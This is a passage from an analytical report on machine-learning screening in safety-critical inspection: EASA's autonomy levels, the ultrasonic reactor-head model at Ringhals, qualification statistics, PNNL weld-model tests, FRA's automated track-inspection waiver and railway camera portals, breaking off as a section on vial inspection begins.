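The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI by how much authority people give it. The second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, sets out Levels 1 to 3. EASA (2026) also lists a Level 0 in a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities. The Strathclyde levels do not correspond exactly to EASA's.

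| EASA level | Who decides | Closest Strathclyde level |
|---|---|---|
| 0: information automation | The system gathers and analyses information without a link to a decision | None |
| 1: assistance | A person decides and acts, with the system's support | 1 |
| 2: human-AI teaming | The system may decide and act, but a person keeps full oversight and can override it at any time | 2, and 3 if the operator actively oversees the system |
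| 3: advanced automation | The system has full authority, and a person monitors it remotely or is not involved | 3, if nobody normally reviews the results |

Where Strathclyde's Level 3 falls on EASA's scale matters because EASA considers the human user still accountable at its own Levels 1 and 2, but acknowledges that transferring authority to the system at its Level 3 may affect who is accountable. Strathclyde's operator can monitor and override the models, which resembles EASA's Level 2, but being able to stop the system is of little use if nothing prompts her to do so. If she receives a clean report after 94 seconds and never opens the scan, the arrangement is closer to EASA's Level 3, regardless of how the procedure describes her role.

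Even Strathclyde's Level 2 fits EASA's second level only loosely. The operator reviews the disputed areas, while EASA expects full oversight of a system that makes decisions. A factory could come closer by having the operator look through the whole C-scan before signing and open B-scans in some areas that neither model marked, though this would use up some of the time the models save.

These levels come from guidance, and EASA is still working on binding rules. In November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI. EASA says the proposal responds to the EU's AI Act and should support AI in the aviation domains the act identifies. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would carry the framework into the rules for each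 domain. From June to 12 August 2026, EASA (2026) consulted on a third issue of the concept paper. This issue covers advanced automation, including operations where the human user is remote or absent. The agency's paper for the September conference still describes both documents as proposals, and suggests that authorities ask applicants who remains responsible when automation is advanced.

For inspection software, the conference paper's advice on tools may matter more than the levels. EASA proposes that a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If an approved organisation relies on the output for safety without such a check, the tool should have a qualification that matches the risk. This would require qualification for Strathclyde's Levels 2 and 3, where areas pass without a human reading the data. Level 1 might not need it, since the operator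 examines all the data. ENIQ would still qualify the model, because the model's marks can influence the operator. An aviation authority that wants an independent check should ask whether the operator reads the scan before or after the marks appear.

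## Reactor head penetrations at Ringhals: the model screens first

In 2025 the Swedish nuclear plant Ringhals used a machine-learning model to screen ultrasonic data before its analysts read it. The analysts distrusted the model during the first outage and read everything themselves, but they relied on it from the start of the second. The plant therefore moved from an advisory arrangement to a supervisory one within a year.

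Trueflaw, a Finnish company that started out making cracked samples for testing inspections, developed the model with EPRI. Trueflaw's *Nuclear Industry First AI Powered Ultrasonic Inspection in Ringhals, Sweden* (2025) names Wesdyne as the inspection vendor and the Swedish Qualification Centre (SQC) as the body that issued the qualification. The plant belongs to the state utility Vattenfall. ASNT's *AI Takes on Key Role in Qualified Ultrasonic Testing*, a notice in the magazine of the American Society for Nondestructive Testing, follows Trueflaw's press release almost word for word and so doesn't independently confirm it. Nearly all the public information about the model's performance at Ringhals comes from Trueflaw and EPRI.

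### Four miles of data

Between 60 and 80 tubes, called penetrations, pass through the lid of a pressurised-water reactor and give operators access to the core to control the nuclear reaction. The leak at Palisades came from a crack in one of these penetrations. Inspectors move an ultrasonic probe over the inside surface of each tube, and analysts read the recordings while the reactor is shut down.

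EPRI Journal's *From Hours to Minutes* (2025) likens the recordings from one lid to four miles of data, in which a suspicious signal may take up a quarter of an inch. It cites an estimate from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), which does research for the NRC, that analysis takes about 90 minutes per penetration. At that rate, reading all the data from a lid once takes analysts 90 to 120 hours. The analysts work in shifts around the clock, and EPRI's Thiago Seuaciuc-Osorio expects them to get tired because they go through the data "one click at a time".

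The inspection uses time-of-flight diffraction, in which one probe sends sound into the metal and another receives it. Some of the sound, called the lateral wave, travels directly between the probes just under the surface. The tip of a crack scatters some of the rest, which arrives later and appears as an arc on the analyst's screen. A crack that starts at the inner surface can also interrupt the lateral wave. The developers trained the model to recognise both patterns.

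### The American trials

EPRI described the model in a technical brief in October 2022. The training data came from retired reactor lids, inspections of new lids before service and mock-ups with known flaws. All the real flaws in these data ran along the tube. To train the model on cracks running around the tube, the developers used "virtual flaws", artificial flaw signals added to recorded data.

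EPRI then tried the model on several sets of data:

| Data | Flag rate | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Past inspections at a US plant where analysts had overlooked or misinterpreted cracks | 13% | Flagged every flawed region |
| 65 penetrations in a new lid | Under 1% | No flaws to find |
| Field trial, data from the previous outage | 5%, then 2% after retraining | Flagged known repairs |
| Field trial, 78 penetrations in the current outage | 2% | Same results as the plant's inspection vendor |
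| Mock qualification | 13% to 59% | Flagged every flawed region |

EPRI does not name the plant in the first row, though its history resembles that of Palisades. A flag might not have been enough at Palisades, because the analysts there had seen the signal and misinterpreted it. The mock qualification had high flag rates partly because its test pieces contained far more flaws than a normal reactor lid.

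In the early 2022 field trial, EPRI's analysts used the model while the vendor's analysts did the official inspection. The two groups communicated only through the utility's staff. With the model, the EPRI team needed about four minutes per penetration and looked at 463 feet of data instead of 4.4 miles. Trueflaw's *AI evaluation of ultrasonic test data successfully completed during field trials* (2022) called it the first trial of its kind. After a second trial in 2023, EPRI (2025) reported that one review had taken about four hours instead of four days. Across the field trials, the model flagged about 3% of the data on average.

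These trials are good evidence about workload but weaker evidence about detection. The brief does not state how many cracks the 78 penetrations contained, and a model's results can easily match those of human analysts when there is little to find.

The team also recorded why the model had flagged each region. About 56% of the flags came from echoes at the edge of the weld or from mechanical causes, and about 13% had no identifiable cause in the tube. EPRI counts only the 13% as false flags, since it wants a person to look at the others. But those others usually lead the analyst to a harmless feature. At Braidwood, a long run of such flags made it easier for analysts to reject one that marked a real flaw.

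EPRI considers this log of causes unnecessary in routine work. But without some version of it, a plant would struggle to notice if the model began flagging different things, which is the kind of change ENIQ wants plants to watch for.

The drop from 5% to 2% came from retraining the model during the outage. The model had kept flagging a harmless feature at the ends of the tubes, so the developers added three files from that plant to its training data and checked the new version against benchmark data. A plant that uses a frozen, qualified model couldn't retrain it during an outage and would have to gather such examples beforehand.

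### Testing the model before the analysts

The method at Ringhals had to pass an open test and a blind test. Ringhals had no suitable mock-ups, so EPRI shipped some from the United States. SQC reviewed and approved them.

In the blind test, the model had to flag every known flaw before any analyst could begin. It flagged them all, and the analysts then received the flagged areas and access to the complete data. Leif Esp, an EPRI manager who worked with Vattenfall, told EPRI Journal that everyone who took the test passed. He did not give the number of candidates, their scores or the number of flaws.

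The requirement for a perfect score from the model matches SQC's rules for inspection procedures. Hjern (2022), in *Qualification Process*, sets out those rules and the more lenient ones for people:

| | Procedure | Analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Number of defects | Generally at least 10 | Same considerations as for the procedure |
| Detection needed to pass | All defects at or above the target size | 80% if the test has 10 or more, all of them if it has fewer |
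| Serious defects | Must detect all | May miss none as deep as the acceptable crack depth |
| False calls | At most 20% of the number of defects | The same limit with 10 or more defects, a separate table with fewer |

Under these rules, a procedure that relies on a screening model can't pass if the model misses a qualifying flaw, because the analysts won't see that area. An analyst may miss two smaller flaws out of ten and still pass. The false-call limit must apply to the analysts' final calls, because a model that flags anything doubtful would make far more than two false calls for every ten defects.

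EPRI had proposed the same first step for an American qualification in 2022, with the exam ending if the model failed to flag a flawed region. EPRI would have shown candidates only the flagged regions. At Ringhals, candidates could also open the unflagged regions, so their results do not measure how well people perform when they look only at flagged ones.

EPRI helped build the model and supplied the test pieces, so SQC's control over the blind data is especially important. Trueflaw's chief executive reports in a set of Finnish slides, *Tekoäly helpottaa laatutason tarkastuksia* (Virkkunen, 2025), that the model had already found all the flaws in a set of qualification data in 2021. If developers had tuned the model on any of the flaws it later met at Ringhals, its perfect score would mean much less. EPRI does not explain in its account how the organisers kept the test data separate.

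### What a perfect trial proves

Suppose a model has a probability *p* of flagging a flaw of the kind in the trial, and that each flaw is an independent test. It then flags all *n* flaws with probability *pⁿ*. To find a 95% lower bound, one looks for the value of *p* at which a perfect score would happen only 5% of the time:

*pⁿ* = 0.05, so *p* = 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Flaws in the trial, all detected | 95% lower bound on detection |
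|---|---|
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 40 | 93% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

A model that finds ten flaws out of ten may find 99% of flaws in general, but the trial cannot rule out a much lower rate, so the bound is not an estimate of how good the model is. A model that finds only 80% of flaws would pass a ten-flaw trial about 11% of the time. If its developers could revise it without improving it and try again on new flaws, it would pass at least one of three trials about 29% of the time. A fair account of a successful trial therefore includes any failed attempts that came before it.

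To support a claim of 90% detection, a trial needs 29 flaws if the model finds them all, but 46 if it misses one.

The formula also assumes that the test flaws represent those in the plant. Ten cracks grown by the same laboratory method may give similar echoes, and three scans of one crack are not three independent tests. Trials usually include difficult flaws on purpose, so a perfect score is stronger evidence than the formula implies. This advantage is smaller for a learned model because it is harder to predict which flaws will be difficult for it.

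If the Ringhals trial used SQC's usual minimum of ten flaws, the perfect score by itself would support only a claim that the detection rate is at least 74%. SQC also reviews a technical justification, so the qualification did not have to rest on the score alone. EPRI's mock qualification used more than five times the data that an American procedure test requires. This is reassuring, but EPRI does not report the number of flaws, so readers cannot calculate the minimum detection rate that its result supports.

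### Why the analysts read everything, and why they stopped

Vattenfall intended from the start to use the model as the primary examination tool, with analysts reading what it flagged. Esp called this "kind of an aggressive first step". Vattenfall wanted to shorten the outage by reducing the hours spent reading data.

The first qualified inspection took place in late May or early June 2025 (Virkkunen's slides give May, while Trueflaw's press release of 3 June refers to "this week"). The analysts did not trust the model's accuracy, so they checked all the data by hand. During this period the model saved them little or no reading, but they could still have caught a crack it missed.

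According to EPRI Journal, the analysts were confident within several days that the model was not missing anything. The plant used it fully from the start of the next outage. Esp reports that this shortened the examination but gives no figures for Ringhals. The journal does not say who authorised the change or whether anyone had set a criterion for making it.

The analysts' early caution let them compare the model's results with their own on real plant data. They could see how often the model flagged harmless features and whether it missed anything they found suspicious. But a few days of agreement is weak evidence that the model detects cracks unless the lid contains a fair number of them. If the analysts had found three real flaws and the model had flagged all three, the lower bound on its detection rate would be 37%. If there were no flaws, even a model that never flagged anything would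 have agreed with the analysts completely.

Trust could therefore grow much faster than the evidence for it. If the flag rate was similar to that in the field trials, the plant's new way of working ended human checking of about 97% of the data.

A plant could make the change more gradually by having analysts read a random tenth of the penetrations in full at each outage. For a lid with 70 penetrations, that would take about ten and a half hours at the normal rate. It would catch only about one in ten of the cracks that the model missed, so it would be more useful for checking data quality and unfamiliar signals than for catching missed cracks. Adding known flaws to the plant's recordings would test detection more directly, and 29 successes would support a claim of a 90% detection rate for flaws of that kind. Since developers also trained the model on virtual flaws, the test flaws would need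 to come from a different source or method.

EPRI's 2022 brief describes the model's output as simple enough to read in a web browser without training. Analysts can probably read the output without training, but they still need training on the model's weaknesses.

### What the Swedish regulator has reported

In May 2026, the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority (Strålsäkerhetsmyndigheten) published its latest overall assessment of the plant, *Rapport om samlad strålsäkerhetsvärdering 2026 för Ringhals AB*, covering February 2024 to December 2025. The report repeats that Swedish law makes the licence holder ultimately responsible for radiation safety. The licence holder is Ringhals AB, not Trueflaw or Wesdyne.

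The authority judged that the company carries out recurring inspections of mechanical equipment systematically, follows its own routines and has enough staff for the work. It welcomed the company's preparations to replace inspection specialists close to retirement. Its review examined how the plant plans inspections, uses experience and works with accredited inspection bodies, so these findings do not evaluate the model. The assessment as a whole leaves out the work of those bodies.

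Safety at the plant was acceptable overall, but the condition of its equipment had worsened, and maintenance was short of people and time. The company had lengthened its 2024 and 2025 outages and spaced the two reactors' outages further apart, partly to reduce stress. Time saved on reading ultrasonic data could help in such a plant if analysts could spend it on difficult signals, but Vattenfall's stated aim was a shorter outage.

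Neither SQC nor Vattenfall appears to have published the trial results. *AI in Action* (Czeszumska, 2026), an EPRI presentation to the European nuclear industry in March 2026, contained no sign of a wider rollout. It described ultrasonic testing as "AI-assisted", with examiners concentrating on the regions that need careful review, and named no other plant.

### Multiplying the model by the analyst

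In a full human review, the analyst has to notice a crack's signal and then recognise it as a crack. Suppose she notices 90% of cracks and correctly identifies 95% of those. She finds 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% of all cracks. (These figures are invented, like those below.)

When a model screens the data, its sensitivity (the share of cracks that it flags) takes the place of the analyst's 90%:

| Model's sensitivity | Analyst confirms 95% | Analyst confirms 85% |
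|---|---|---|
| 99% | 94.1% | 84.2% |
| 90% | 85.5% | 76.5% |
| 74% | 70.3% | 62.9% |

Screening matches full review if the model flags at least 90% of cracks and the analyst confirms them as reliably as before. A trial in which the model flagged all 29 of 29 flaws would support the 90% figure. With only ten flaws, even a perfect result would leave open the possibility that screening finds only 70.3%.

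A very sensitive model can still be worse than full review if the analyst becomes too ready to dismiss flags. In the top row, a fall in her confirmation rate from 95% to 85% eliminates the benefit. The rate could also rise, since she has more time for each signal and hasn't spent hours on clean data. EPRI expects an increase, which is plausible, but a plant would have to measure the rate by testing analysts on a realistic mixture of flags.

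Fatigue also affects the comparison. If a tired analyst notices only 75% of cracks in a full review, she finds 71.3% in total, and even the bottom row of the table is almost as good. Plants seldom know what share of cracks their tired analysts notice, so a developer can promise an improvement over tired humans without anyone having measured how they perform on that component.

A second reading improves full review more than it improves review of the model's flags alone. EPRI refers to an independent secondary review that the industry requires, and suggests that the model could reduce the number of qualified examiners needed. If two analysts independently read all the data, each finds 85.5% of flaws, and the plant follows up anything either reports, together they find 97.9%. If both read only the flags from a model with 90% sensitivity, and each confirms 95% of the flaws it flagged, they find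 89.8%. Additional analysts could not raise this above 90%, because they would not see the flaws the model missed.

As a compromise, one analyst could read everything and another could read only what the model flags. If their misses were independent, they too would find 97.9%, because the second analyst and the model together find 85.5%, the same as another full reader. This would save nearly half the reading. As with any panel, the figure would be lower if the analysts and the model tended to miss the same things, but at least one person would have looked at all the data.

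### Tests on dissimilar metal welds

PNNL has independently tested another Trueflaw model on a different component, the dissimilar metal welds that join pipes to nozzles made of another metal. The coarse grain of these welds scatters sound and produces confusing echoes. *Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Automated Data Analysis* (Elen, Prowant and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for the NRC.

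The researchers scanned mock-ups containing cracks made by repeated heating and cooling, and a few notches. They used the same scanning procedure that had produced the model's training data, which should have favoured the model. An experienced ultrasonic inspector then compared each indication in the model's report with the known flaws.

The April 2025 version detected 92.5% of the flaws and missed three, which implies 37 detections out of 40. The slides give 95% bounds of 81.5% and 99.2%. Precision was 0.44, which works out at about 47 false reports out of about 84 graded.

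An analyst would have seen more than 84 entries, because the model often reported one flaw several times, for instance once for its tip and again for an echo that had changed form in the metal. The researchers rejected the repeats without counting them as false calls. This is reasonable for measuring detection, but someone at the plant would still have to work out which entries belonged to the same crack.

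The slides also report a false-call probability of 44%, defined only as "the likelihood that flaws will be incorrectly identified within the inspection", with no denominator. It isn't the share of reports that were false, because a precision of 0.44 would make that share 56%. Readers can't check whether it is the share of sound regions in which the model made a false call, because the slides don't count sound regions and describe true negatives as not applicable to this kind of model. The match between 44% and 0.44 could be a coincidence or a labelling error. Until PNNL publishes the calculation, the precision is the safer number to use.

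Precision, however, depends on how many flaws the samples contain, and these mock-ups had 40. In a real plant with one crack and a similar number of false calls, about 2% of the reports would be correct, and an analyst would have to review dozens of harmless signals to find the crack.

A newer version detected every flaw but made more false calls. Elen and colleagues date it to June 2025, while Elen gives July in a later poster, *Evaluation of Automated Data Analysis Systems for In-Service Inspections*. If the test set was the same and Trueflaw did not adjust the new model in response to the first results, 40 detections out of 40 support a lower bound of about 93% on the detection rate. Neither account explains what Trueflaw changed. Lowering the reporting threshold could have produced the same pattern without making the model better at telling cracks from other echoes.

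The PNNL slides report an experiment in which the researchers trained another model, a neural network, on a steel plate with saw cuts and tested it on a pipe section with real cracks. It classified all 352 sound samples correctly but also classified all 128 flawed samples as sound. Its accuracy was 73% even though it detected no cracks, so a plant that accepted a model on accuracy alone could install one that misses every flaw.

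None of this measures how well the model at Ringhals performs, because that model analyzes a different kind of ultrasonic data from a different component. PNNL's poster lists models for head penetrations among those PNNL still has to evaluate.

### The NRC and analysis without human review

The NRC does not appear to have published a position on ultrasonic analysis without human review. According to an older NRC presentation, the agency's research is meant to give it a technical basis for decisions about changes to the engineering code that governs these inspections, and about relief requests, in which a plant asks permission to depart from the code.

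The work it has sponsored at PNNL focuses on assisted analysis. Elen and colleagues expected in June 2025 that machine-learning systems would soon be able to pass the American performance tests for head penetrations. Passing would show that a procedure using such a system can find the required flaws in a test, but it would not by itself permit a plant to do without analysts.

EPRI Journal reports that regulators support current uses that keep analysts involved, and that fully automated analysis would need substantial further evidence and changes to regulations. This is EPRI's account of regulators in general, not a statement by the NRC. For now, EPRI says vendors can develop AI-assisted procedures for qualification under the American code. It also says utilities can, after some training, use the model as a backup to check a vendor's results without qualifying the model. ENIQ would require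 qualification even for that use.

In these accounts, "assisted" can describe either an advisory or a supervisory arrangement. If the model flags 3% of the data, a supervisory arrangement already leaves the other 97% without human review, and full automation would change only how the flagged 3% is handled. An NRC requirement to keep analysts involved could mean that a person must confirm every crack or that a person must look at all the data, and these would have very different effects.

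## Railway axles, track and passing trains: when machines replace some human inspections

In Finland, the testing company Dekra has used a screening model on ultrasonic scans of hollow railway axles since 2019, six years before the analysts at Ringhals began working with one. Dekra's inspector looks only at the places the model marks. The public account of this case is one slide by Virkkunen of Trueflaw.

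### A list of places to check

A hollow axle has a hole along its whole length, so an inspector can search for cracks from the inside. *Ultrasonic hollow axles inspection system (HPS)*, a page from the German research institute Fraunhofer IZFP, explains how inspectors originally did this by hand. They pushed a probe into the hole on a rod and turned it evenly to cover the full circumference while watching the echoes. People clearly affect how reliable such work is, but *Human-related risks in the nondestructive testing (NDT) of hollow railway axles* notes that there are very few published studies of this in railway maintenance. There is therefore no well-measured human performance to compare an axle inspection model against.

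In the Dekra inspection, a machine moves the probe. The model searches the recording for possible flaws and lists the places to check in a PDF report. This is a supervisory arrangement, like the one at Ringhals.

Virkkunen describes the data as noisy, especially from old axles. This matters because fatigue cracks grow as an axle turns under load, and old axles have usually turned the most. Dekra could test whether noise makes the model miss cracks by adding known flaws to recordings from old and new axles and comparing the results. Virkkunen gives no flag rate, detection rate or false-call rate for old or new axles.

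The PDF lists the places the model marked. That list alone doesn't show whether the inspector opened each one, what she concluded or who returned the axle to service. If the axle later breaks somewhere that isn't on the list, investigators will also need the original scan to find out whether the crack had produced an echo.

### What a track inspector does

On American railways, human inspectors look for every kind of track defect, and machines measure some kinds. The dispute is about how often people must inspect the track in person.

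The Code of Federal Regulations (2026) requires an inspector to walk the track, or to drive along it slowly enough to see its condition. Inspectors must check Class 4 and 5 track, where freight trains may run at up to 60 and 80 mph respectively, twice a week, at least a day apart. Slower main lines need two inspections a week if they carry regular passenger trains or more than ten million gross tons a year, and one a week otherwise. Someone must also inspect every switch on foot each month. Measuring devices may supplement these inspections.

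Each railroad designates its own inspectors. According to the Code of Federal Regulations, they need a year's experience, or some experience combined with training, and must show the railroad that they can detect defects and prescribe a remedy. An inspector who finds a defect must start remedial action immediately, for example by imposing a lower speed limit (a slow order). The track inspector therefore makes the first decision about what to do about a defect, although a more senior person may review it. An analyst of weld data usually has no such authority over the pipe.

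### What a geometry car measures

A track geometry measurement system records the position of the rails under the weight of a train. It measures the gauge (the distance between the rails), the height and sideways alignment of each rail, the difference in height between the two rails, and how quickly that difference changes along the track. It also calculates the maximum speed allowed on curves. Some systems have a crew, while autonomous ones can ride in a boxcar on an ordinary freight train.

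The system compares each measurement with a fixed limit for that class of track. This needs no machine learning, and a person with a measuring tool can go to the spot and check the result. The limits are also easy to change. In May 2026 the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) removed its limit on "runoff", one of five measures of the track surface, and kept its limits on the other four (FRA bulletin, 2026). A railroad can delete one limit from its software, but a model trained on examples of the old defects might need retraining.

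Geometry systems do not detect a cracked joint bar (the plate that joins two rails) or a chipped switch point, and they may detect a rotten crosstie only once the rails above it move. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Track and Structures Compliance Manual* (2026) lists all three among the defects that can justify a penalty. Railroads can add cameras and ground-penetrating radar to detect more kinds of defect, but the new FRA waiver is based on geometry measurements.

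FRA has required automated measurement of wear in concrete crossties on many faster lines since 2012. These measurements supplement the visual inspections, and a qualified person must check every reported exception on site within 48 hours.

### From test programmes to a national waiver

In 2018 FRA approved test programmes that combined geometry runs with fewer visual inspections at the largest freight railroads. It granted BNSF Railway a broader waiver in January 2021 but refused Norfolk Southern a similar one in 2022. A working group of FRA's advisory committee met 11 times to discuss the results, but the committee's task ended in March 2024 without a consensus.

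BNSF's dispute with FRA also reached the Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals. The court called FRA's reasons for a denial "arbitrary and capricious", according to the Alliance for Innovation and Infrastructure's *Automated Track Inspection Goes National*, which was written in support of the technology. The court also found BNSF's safety claims "evidence-based", but a ruling on an agency's reasoning doesn't establish how many defects either method finds. FRA later proposed a rule meant to keep automated inspections from eliminating jobs, according to Trains' *FRA action opens door for increased automated track inspections*.

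In April 2025, the Association of American Railroads (AAR) asked the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) to let its members inspect by eye twice a month. In December, the FRA (2025) partly agreed, granting a five-year waiver open to any railroad that accepts its conditions.

| | Usual rule on busy main lines | AAR's request | Waiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual inspection | Twice a week | Twice a month | Once a week |
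| Geometry run | Optional | Monthly | At least monthly |
| Protecting trains from a geometry defect | At once, if an inspector finds it | Within 72 hours | Within 24 hours of notification |
| Same, for a severe defect | At once, if an inspector finds it | Within 48 hours | On notification |
| Too many defects | No comparable rule | Return to the usual visits after two months | Return to the usual visits the next week |

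A severe defect here is one that forces a drop of at least two speed classes. The 24-hour limit starts when a person trained and qualified by the railroad validates the data. FRA requires this review to be prompt but sets no deadline for it, so trains may keep running over a defect the system has already recorded.

Every exception counts as a defect unless the reviewer finds it erroneous. For example, a gauge reading may jump misleadingly at a frog, the part of a switch where two rails cross. Someone must then go to the track and check each remaining defect. This default is safer than the practice at Braidwood, where analysts had to accept a flag before anyone followed it up. But one reviewer in the office can still dismiss a true exception. The monthly reports FRA requires must list defects and their on-site measurements, but not the dismissed exceptions or the reviewer's name.

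To keep the reduced schedule, a railroad must stay at or below 2.0 geometry defects and 0.1 severe ones per 100 miles tested. It calculates these rates over groups of lines that it proposes itself, and the size of a group can change the result. In a 500-mile group, a single severe defect on one run gives a rate of 0.2 and brings back the second weekly inspection. In a 1,000-mile group, the same defect gives a rate of 0.1, which is acceptable. The severe defect also counts towards the limit of 2.0, so the larger group could have another 19 ordinary defects and stay within the limits, even if all 19 were on one 50-mile stretch.

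A railroad could also lower the rate by slowing trains, because a dip that breaks the limit for 60 mph may be acceptable at 25 mph. FRA encourages slow orders that stay in place until the track is repaired. It forbids railroads from imposing a blanket slow order just before a geometry run and lifting it afterwards without doing any work.

### What the unions and the railroads argue

Labour unions opposed the request, as did members of Congress including Larsen and Titus (2025), who objected to the 72-hour window and to fewer inspections. Track inspectors told FRA that experience matters a great deal when inspecting switches and other complicated trackwork. The waiver keeps the monthly walking inspection of switches, but it does not require geometry runs on diverging routes or crossovers. Inspectors can therefore visit these places less often without any increase in measurement.

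Railroads replied that geometry runs find defects earlier, that inspectors could spend more time on high-risk places, and that fewer visits would mean fewer injuries to inspectors. In its decision, FRA asked for data on these claims. Railroads that want to prove them must propose a measure and report it monthly. Railroads that don't may still use the waiver.

The Brotherhood of Maintenance of Way Employes Division, which represents track workers, says automated inspection can detect only 26% of track defects and the other 74% need a human, as quoted in the Altoona Mirror's *Norfolk Southern* (2026). The union wants more frequent geometry runs with no reduction in inspectors' visits. Its percentages describe what each method can detect, not what an inspector finds on an ordinary day. In 2021, an Amtrak train derailed near Joplin, Montana, and three people died. Investigators blamed worn rail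 and other defects that BNSF's inspector had probably missed because of his workload, according to The Independent's *Rail regulators accused of ignoring safety recommendations after shocking number of accidents*.

The AAR's best-known figure is a 90% reduction in geometry defects "in some cases", which its spokesman gave in FreightWaves' *FRA Greenlights Expanded Rail Track Tech Tests*. If this figure measures defects per mile tested, as FRA's does, more frequent testing could produce most of the reduction. Suppose 100 miles of track develop 12 geometry defects a year, and the railroad repairs each one only after a geometry run. One run a year finds 12 defects per 100 miles tested. Monthly runs find one defect per 100 miles tested, which is 92% fewer, although the track deteriorates just as fast. The change is still valuable because the average defect lasts half a month instead of six months,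 but it comes from the additional runs, so it doesn't justify fewer visits by inspectors.

The two percentages are compatible. If geometry defects make up 26% of all defects and fall by 90%, the total falls by about 23%. The benefit would disappear if fewer visits allowed the other 74% to rise by about a third. This comparison also wrongly treats all defects as equally dangerous.

### How long a defect waits

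How often someone inspects matters as much as what they can detect. If inspections are *T* days apart and each has a chance *q* of finding a certain defect, a defect that appears at a random moment waits on average:

*T* × (1/*q* − 1/2) days

| Inspection by eye | Inspector always sees it | Sees it half the time | Sees it one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice a week | 1.8 days | 5.3 days | 33 days |
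| Once a week | 3.5 days | 10.5 days | 67 days |
| Twice a month | 7.6 days | 22.8 days | 145 days |

A monthly geometry run that never missed would find a geometry defect after 15 days on average. It is much better than any of these schedules for a subtle fault that an inspector sees one time in ten. For a fault that inspectors see half the time, a weekly visit is quicker than the perfect machine. And for a broken joint bar the geometry run may be no help at all, so halving the visits doubles the wait. (The formula assumes that each visit is a fresh chance. An inspector who overlooks something on Monday may well overlook it again on Thursday, which would make the waits longer.)

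Both sides would have stronger evidence if railroads had consistently reduced inspections during the trials. The Hill's *Railroads will be allowed to reduce inspections and rely more on technology* reports the industry's claim that safety improved at BNSF and Norfolk Southern even when inspections fell to twice a month. But FRA pointed out in its decision that several railroads in the trials never went below the legal minimum, so their results can support adding geometry runs but not removing inspectors. FRA chose weekly inspections partly because that was the most common schedule in the trials, and it will consider further cuts after the first year.

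The same problem has already appeared under the new waiver, which the union says has covered Norfolk Southern's line through Altoona, Pennsylvania, since 2 August 2026. Four trains derailed just west of the city that year, two of them after that date. But the railroad told the Altoona Mirror that it had not reduced visual inspections in the region, so neither critics nor the railroad can use the line's record under the waiver as evidence of how fewer inspections affect safety.

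CSX planned to start in July on more than 3,000 route miles, with equipment that included nine autonomous boxcars. The Federal Railroad Administration can check the railroads' measurements with its own programme, for which it lists seven geometry cars. *Amendment Offered by Ms. Titus of Nevada* would restore, by law, two visual inspections a week on main lines of Class 3 and above.

### Learned models inside the rail and beside the track

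Machine learning is more useful where a fixed limit can't separate defects from harmless signals, for example in ultrasonic testing for cracks inside rails. Tyystjärvi, Jessen-Juhler and colleagues explain in *Next-Generation Ultrasonic Testing of Rails using AI* that several probes moving at speed produce a great deal of data, which is hard to evaluate reliably.

American rules limit how far ultrasonic rail inspection can be automated. An ultrasonic run counts as a valid search only if a qualified operator interprets the equipment's responses. When a test vehicle runs continuously and specialists read the data afterwards, a qualified person must review and interpret the data, and another qualified person must check every suspect location on the track. A model could probably help these people. It is less clear whether it could screen out most of the data, because the rule does not specify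 whether "review" means all the data or only what the software marks.

Camera portals photograph the cars of trains passing at normal speed, and machine-learning models search the images for damaged or missing parts. Norfolk Southern opened one of these portals at Leetonia, Ohio, in 2023. Staff at the railroad's operations centre review urgent alerts. A dispatcher can then radio the crew to stop, and the crew can stop without an order if they think the train is unsafe.

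At 60 mph, a train travels ten miles with the suspected defect during a ten-minute review. A broken wheel can't wait until the next yard, though a loose ladder probably can. For the most dangerous defects, a railroad may do better to stop the train first and have a person look at the image afterwards. The machine would then decide whether to stop the train, and a false call would delay it. This would be tolerable only if false calls were rare, since a busy portal scans thousands of cars.

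### Who answers when the machine reports a defect, or reports nothing

The track's owner has the main duty. An owner who "knows or has notice" of a defect must repair it, stop the trains, or run them under a qualified person's authority and within the rules' conditions. An owner can assign responsibility for the track to another company in writing, but FRA may still hold either or both responsible.

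If a geometry system reports a defect and no one acts, the report can be evidence against the railroad. FRA's manual, which isn't binding law, advises inspectors that automated inspection records can show that an owner actually knew of a defect. Under the waiver, the 24 hours begin only with human validation, so a railroad might argue that an unread report gave it no notice. This would be a weak defence if the report had gone unread for days, because the waiver also forbids unreasonable delay in reading it. Each day that a violation continues is a separate offence.

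A track owner can also be responsible for a defect that the machine does not report. FRA treats owners as knowing about any defect they would have found by inspecting with reasonable care. For example, rust on the broken face of a joint bar can show that the break existed at the last inspection. A geometry report showing no defects would not excuse the railroad, because the weekly visual inspection should have found the break.

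Requiring fewer inspections may also reduce the number of defects the owner has a duty to know about. Suppose an inspector visits on Monday, a joint bar breaks on Tuesday and a train derails on Friday. If a second visit was due on Thursday, FRA can argue that a careful inspection would have revealed the break. Under the waiver, the next visit may not be due until the following Monday, so no required inspection would have revealed the break before the derailment. The railroad might then escape a penalty even though the derailment happened partly because nobody inspected the track on Thursday. FRA would have approved that gap, and it can respond by pausing or withdrawing the waiver.

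FRA may fine individual inspectors only for wilful violations. A contractor that performs a required inspection for a railroad must follow the same standards as the railroad and can also face penalties. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires the person who makes a visual inspection to sign a record of it the same day. The signature covers only what that person inspected on that visit, and the railroad remains responsible for the days when it sent no one.

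## Injectable medicines: the machine accepts or rejects each vial, a person releases the batch

The person who releases a batch of injectable medicine answers for up to several hundred thousand vials, whereas a track inspector signs only for the track he has inspected. On an automated line, a machine has accepted each of those vials, and nobody may have looked at most of them. Manufacturers were using this autonomous arrangement decades before they added deep learning.

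### Why manufacturers inspect every vial

An injection bypasses the skin and the gut, which normally keep germs and debris out of the body. A cracked vial or a loose cap can let in bacteria, and any particles in the liquid go into the patient. Manufacturing rules therefore require manufacturers to inspect every container after filling and closing it. Checking only a sample would not be enough, because inspectors can learn little about cracks in one vial by examining another.

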